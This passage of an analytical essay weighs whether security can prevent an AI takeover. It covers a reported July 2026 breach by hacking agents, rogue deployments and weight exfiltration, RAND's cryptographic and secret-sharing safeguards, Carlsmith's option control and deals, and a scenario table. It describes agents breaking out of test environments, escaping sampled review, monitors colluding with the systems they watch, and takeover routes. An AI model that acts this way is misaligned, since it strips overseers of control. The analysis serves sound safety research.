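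Others distrust the warnings because of who benefits from them. A Lawfare article says OpenAI turned the breach into something like a product demonstration, but explicitly does not suggest that the company staged it. Because a frightening account of a model also advertises it, there is reason to discount OpenAI's description of how capable its agents were. There is less reason to doubt the breach itself, since Hugging Face independently reconstructed much of it and had no interest in making OpenAI's model look good.

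The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up lasting deployments inside OpenAI, or even copied out their own weights, after July 12. Neither has been reported, and he doubts that either happened, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. That is a good argument against a deployment as conspicuous as the one in July, but a less conspicuous one might have no obvious consequences for months.

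Even a hidden group that controlled an AI company would depend on people to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* about how soon this could change. Cotra thinks AI systems that could keep growing their own population without humans are nearly imminent, while Lee thinks they may never exist. If Lee is right, a takeover that killed or disabled most people would destroy the AI systems too. The AI systems could still try to rule over a working human population, but the workers they need can refuse to cooperate, which gives defenders more time and more ways to resist.

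### Limits that apply to any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent*, a summary of their RAND report, that people might be able to design security against something much more intelligent than themselves. They hypothesize that a superintelligent system would still have to obey physics, information theory and the limits of computation, and that engineers could build safeguards around those limits. They hope to make attacks slow, resource-intensive and easy to notice, but don't promise perfect protection.

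They borrow their terms from security engineering. A primitive is a basic building block, such as a cipher. A protocol is a set of rules for combining primitives, and practices are the habits that keep the protocol usable for people. The threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, matters most here because "superintelligent" is too vague to design against. An engineer needs to know, for example, whether the attacker can read a computer's memory or only intercept messages.

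Their example involves Alice and Bob, the traditional names for two people who want to communicate privately, and an AI adversary they call AIvan. AIvan wants to read a message. He starts by finding stored keys, and over the course of the example he becomes capable enough to invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding defences:

- They move their keys to a place with no network connection.
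- They put the equipment behind metal shielding that blocks stray radio signals.
- They switch to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers.
- They end up with a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a string of truly random digits as long as the message.

A one-time pad has been mathematically proven secure, while the quantum-resistant ciphers rely on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve.

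### A limit with a proof

To use a one-time pad, Alice writes her message *m* as a string of zeros and ones. She compares it digit by digit with a random key *k* of the same length, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is the coded text *c*, usually written c = m ⊕ k. Bob has the same key and repeats the operation on *c* to get the message back.

If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the coded text is 1101. If AIvan intercepts 1101, he can't tell whether the message was 1011, 0000 (with the key 1101) or 1111 (with the key 0010). For every possible message there is exactly one key that produces 1101, and all keys are equally likely. AIvan can therefore learn only the message's length from the coded text alone, however intelligent he is.

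The American mathematician Claude Shannon published this proof in the 1940s. The proof holds only if the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. Soviet intelligence used one-time pads in the same decade, but the Soviet Union had issued some pages twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

The pad is also inconvenient. To encrypt a terabyte of model weights, a company would need a terabyte of random key, which it would have to deliver and guard as carefully as the weights. It would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model. The pad is much better suited to short messages. A thousand shutdown orders of 100 characters each would need only about 100 kilobytes of key, which an officer could carry to a data centre in advance. The pad doesn't verify who sent an order, so the data centre would also need an authentication code, and there are codes with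 similarly strong security proofs.

Some physical limits are almost as firm. Erasing one digit in an ordinary computer takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the engineering. At room temperature, a computer that worked at this minimum and tried every possible 256-digit binary key would use more than 20 billion trillion times the energy the sun gives off in a year. No attacker will find such a key by trying them all, but one who discovers a flaw in the cipher doesn't have to. For most ciphers, nobody has proved that no such flaw exists.

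### Limits that people only assume

RSA, a widely used method of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large primes whose product is a given number. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a set of challenge numbers. The record had been 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020, until Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 in September 2026. John D. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the security of a key that size at 74 bits, so breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys of a simpler cipher.

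Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing free software to run on graphics chips. The two records came from engineering rather than a new way of factoring.

Current RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits, which standards bodies rate at about 112 bits of security. With known methods, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 275 billion (2^38) times as much work as breaking an 862-bit key. The September records therefore don't directly threaten current keys.

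Assumed limits can also last longer than experts expect. In December 2009, a team factored a 768-bit number. *768-bit RSA key factored*, on Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes the team as saying it was reasonable to expect that an academic effort could factor a 1,024-bit number well within the next decade. Almost 17 years later, the record for the RSA challenge numbers was still 128 bits short of 1,024.

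Other assumptions have turned out to be false. Computer scientists had long supposed that no method could solve two standard problems substantially faster than the known methods. One problem, 3SUM, is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that both suppositions were wrong, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

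For 3SUM, the number of steps for a list of *n* numbers falls from roughly n² to n^1.9992. With a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the new method involves. Common encryption doesn't depend on either problem, so the result doesn't break it. The result matters because experts had studied these problems for decades and built other results on the assumption that they were hard, before an AI system showed otherwise. Ciphers meant to resist quantum computers depend on the same general kind of assumption, and people have studied some of those assumptions for less time.

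A sensible defender would prepare for a cipher to fail by being ready to replace it quickly, protecting the most important secrets with more than one kind of cipher, and reserving provably secure methods for short messages that must never leak. These precautions are compatible with Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach, but the need for them makes it less reassuring, because defenders can't know which of their assumed limits are real if the attacker is better at mathematics than they are.

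### People, keys and the rest of the world

AIvan could persuade Alice to tell him what the message says instead of trying to break the cipher. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect this kind of attack, but they think persuasion is uncertain and likely to attract attention. They propose making persuasion harder by requiring several people to act together.

One way to do this is secret sharing, in which a program splits a key into five pieces so that any three recover it but two provably reveal nothing about it. Suppose AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading any one holder. If one person held the whole key, he would have a 10% chance of getting it. With five holders who decide independently and three pieces needed, his chance is about 0.9%. He is also almost certain to meet at least one person who refuses and can warn the others. Requiring all five pieces would reduce his chance to 1 in 100,000, but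 then losing one piece would lock everyone out.

The holders may not decide independently. If AIvan invents an emergency that convinces one of them, it may convince the rest. Threats against several holders' families at once would have a similar effect. Five holders with the same training and boss provide less protection than five from organisations that distrust each other.

A broader objection is that human attackers have already got past several of the safeguards that RAND recommends, including air gaps, which Stuxnet crossed. It would be strange to rely on these safeguards against a superintelligent attacker when they have failed against people. The reply is that those failures mostly came from lapses around the safeguards, such as the devices that workers carried into Natanz, and that stricter practice might have prevented them. That is fair, but the laws of physics don't prevent carelessness,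 and a superintelligent attacker would look for such lapses.

A more serious difficulty is how much there is to protect. RAND's proposal is meant to protect critical infrastructure wherever an AI system attacks it. This has an advantage over guarding one company's models, since a water system that can resist any attacker is also safe from stolen models, open-weight models and criminals. But a country would have to apply such measures to its weapons, laboratories, food, water, power and vehicles, and so would its neighbours. Carefully evaluating each safeguard could take years, which may be too long if AI progress is fast. Encryption also wouldn't help against a new kind of weapon that works without attacking computers.

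The example with Alice and Bob also places the AI system outside the conversation, but an AI company's own agents are often part of it. If Alice has asked an AI assistant to write the message, the assistant already has the text, so the one-time pad doesn't protect the message from the assistant.

### Leaving an AI system without good options

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats security as part of a wider plan. Developers can try to give an AI system safe motives, and they can also try to control its options. If the system never has an option with a real chance of leading to a takeover, preventing one doesn't depend on its motives. A system's options depend on its abilities and its surroundings, so developers can limit either.

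Carlsmith thinks this approach deserves more attention than it usually gets, particularly for systems around or somewhat above human level. He is much more pessimistic about humans using it to contain a full superintelligence with help only from weak AI systems. Such a system might think of strategies that no human would, and people might not recognise some of them even as they happened.

Supervision can also cover too few actions. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that reviews one action in 1,000. A system that needs only five bad actions to copy itself out would have a 99.5% chance of escaping review. Reviewing one action in five would cut that chance to 33%, which is still high. If a system needed 1,000 bad actions, a company reviewing one in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, though perhaps only after the system had finished.

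A company could have other powerful AI systems review everything. But Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence. If so, the reviewers and the AI they review might together be able to take over, and the company would have to prevent them from cooperating.

He also considers deals, in which developers try to make cooperating with people a better way for an AI system to get what it wants than taking over. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 10. It would gain by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success was above 10%. If good security cut that chance from 15% to 5%, the system would do better to cooperate, even though a takeover was still possible. Without better security, people could get the same result by offering a reward worth 20, which would raise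 the threshold to 20%.

For a deal to work, the system would have to believe that people would keep their promise, which is easier for a reward it gets soon than for one due in 50 years. A system that expected its developer to retrain it whatever it did might also see almost no value in cooperating, and even a 1% chance of a successful takeover would then be worth taking. Deals therefore need to be combined with security, because without it the system could take whatever people were offering, and more.

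### Whether every developer would keep it up

The premise that all developers will have good security is the weakest of the three on present evidence. Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading company could stop sophisticated insiders or states with zero-day attacks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) draws on RAND's findings to suggest that the private sector may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure.

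The number of developers makes this harder. Suppose five companies each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding a serious lapse in any given year. The chance that all five avoid one is 77% over one year, but only 28% over five years. If each company's annual chance is 99%, the five-year figure is 78%. A lapse isn't a takeover, and most lapses would probably do limited damage. Still, the premise has to hold for the least careful developer in a bad year, so evidence about the best company's usual practice is weak support for it.

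One government project would have fewer sites to protect and could use the intelligence services to protect them. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people across most tasks. But the commission's aim was to win a race, which is one of the main reasons companies give for skimping on security. With a single project, one failure would also be a failure of the whole system, and whoever ran the project would hold a great deal of power.

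Competition affects companies in much the same way. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies are already developing AI so fast that they have to cut all kinds of corners. She added that customers and governments care much less than the companies do about which product comes out a little earlier. If so, the public might lose little from rules that slowed every company equally, although a company that slowed down alone could lose a lot.

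In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it. Other signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab had a robust solution to the problems behind the July breach, according to Platformer. He supported the effort because it could give everyone more time.

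The statement shows that many insiders don't believe the premise holds at the current pace of AI development. Cynics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. Both could be true. Either way, a slowdown would give defenders useful time, provided it also applied to the work companies do in private.

Open-weight models are a separate problem because nobody can guard them after release. Cotra thinks they are much less dangerous than the leading closed models at any given time. By the time an open model can do what OpenAI's agents did in July, she expects the leading models to be able to do far worse. The leading models also have enormous computing power within reach, while an open model operating outside anyone's control would have to find its own.

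This is a good reason to guard the leading companies first, but it doesn't make the premise true. An ability that is dangerous this year will still be dangerous when anybody can download it, unless the world has become harder to attack by then. Patel worries that AI agents might spread through badly secured computers and become as hard to get rid of as Florida's mosquitoes. Such agents might be too weak to take over anything, but they could still make a stronger system harder to deal with, because investigators would have trouble telling it apart from the weaker ones.

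Security must also cover internal use, because a company can protect its product well and its research cluster badly, as OpenAI did. Good security has to withstand deadlines, new equipment and staff requests for exceptions. The premise requires companies to maintain their defences for as long as such systems exist, and no industry has a record of doing that without oversight.

### Cases in which security is enough, and cases in which it isn't

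How much security can do to prevent an AI takeover depends on the AI system's capabilities, its goals and how people use it. The verdicts below are rough judgements.

| AI system | What it wants | Security around it | What the security does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents like those of July 2026 | A high test score | Offline network, records they can't alter | Suffices |
| The same agents | A high test score | A shared server with a route to the internet | Fails to prevent a breach, though a takeover is unlikely |
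| Thousands of copies of an expert-level system | Lasting power | About SL4, close monitoring | Buys time |
| The same copies | Lasting power | Lightly guarded internal use | Buys little time |
| An expert-level system | Something people could give it | Strong, with a credible deal | May suffice |
| A system that obeys whoever runs it | Whatever the user wants | Weights well protected, users vetted | Suffices until someone else builds an equal |
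| A superintelligent system | Lasting power | Completely sealed, with no output | Suffices, but the system is useless |
| A superintelligent system | Lasting power | SL5, but people build what it designs | Close to irrelevant |
| A system that already runs armies and ministries | Lasting power | Strong access controls | Irrelevant, unless some powers stay out of its reach |

The first two rows differ mostly in expense and inconvenience, and ordinary security has the most to offer here. A company that tests hacking agents on a disconnected network doesn't need to know their aims. If the agents do get out of the test network, those that aim only for a high score have no particular reason to attempt anything larger. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the agents' narrow aims, and the next model may have different ones.

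Against an expert-level system that wants lasting power, security gives defenders time by forcing the system to take risks. It has to get past several barriers without raising an alarm, and each failure gives staff a chance to discover what the system is. METR's findings from early 2026 described roughly this situation, in which agents could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't defend it against a serious search. The defenders' advantage shrinks as the system improves, unless their monitoring and AI assistance improve as fast.

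The time is valuable only if people use it. Officials who took part in RAND's exercises on a rogue AI attack concluded that the response would depend on what they had built beforehand. They wanted a quick way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could keep working under attack, and a detailed plan. A company could use the time to find out why its model sought power and to train a safer one. If it instead trained a stronger model by the same methods, it would face the same problem again from a more capable system.

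Protecting the weights matters most when the system is obedient. The danger then comes from a person, perhaps a dictator or a faction inside the company, and a thief who got the weights could use the system at once. A thief who failed would have to build a comparable system or wait for an open model to catch up. Vetting customers doesn't protect against the company's own leaders, who don't need to steal anything. To guard against them, the company would need controls that its chief executive couldn't switch off.

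How well security can contain a superintelligent system depends largely on what people ask it for. If they ask only for proofs of theorems they have stated themselves, and check each proof with a simple program on an isolated computer, the system has very little opportunity to influence them. If they ask for a medicine, trials may catch an ordinary poison but not necessarily a harm designed to appear ten years later. If they ask for a plan to win a war and follow it because they are losing, the strength of the containment hardly matters, because they are carrying out the system's plan themselves.
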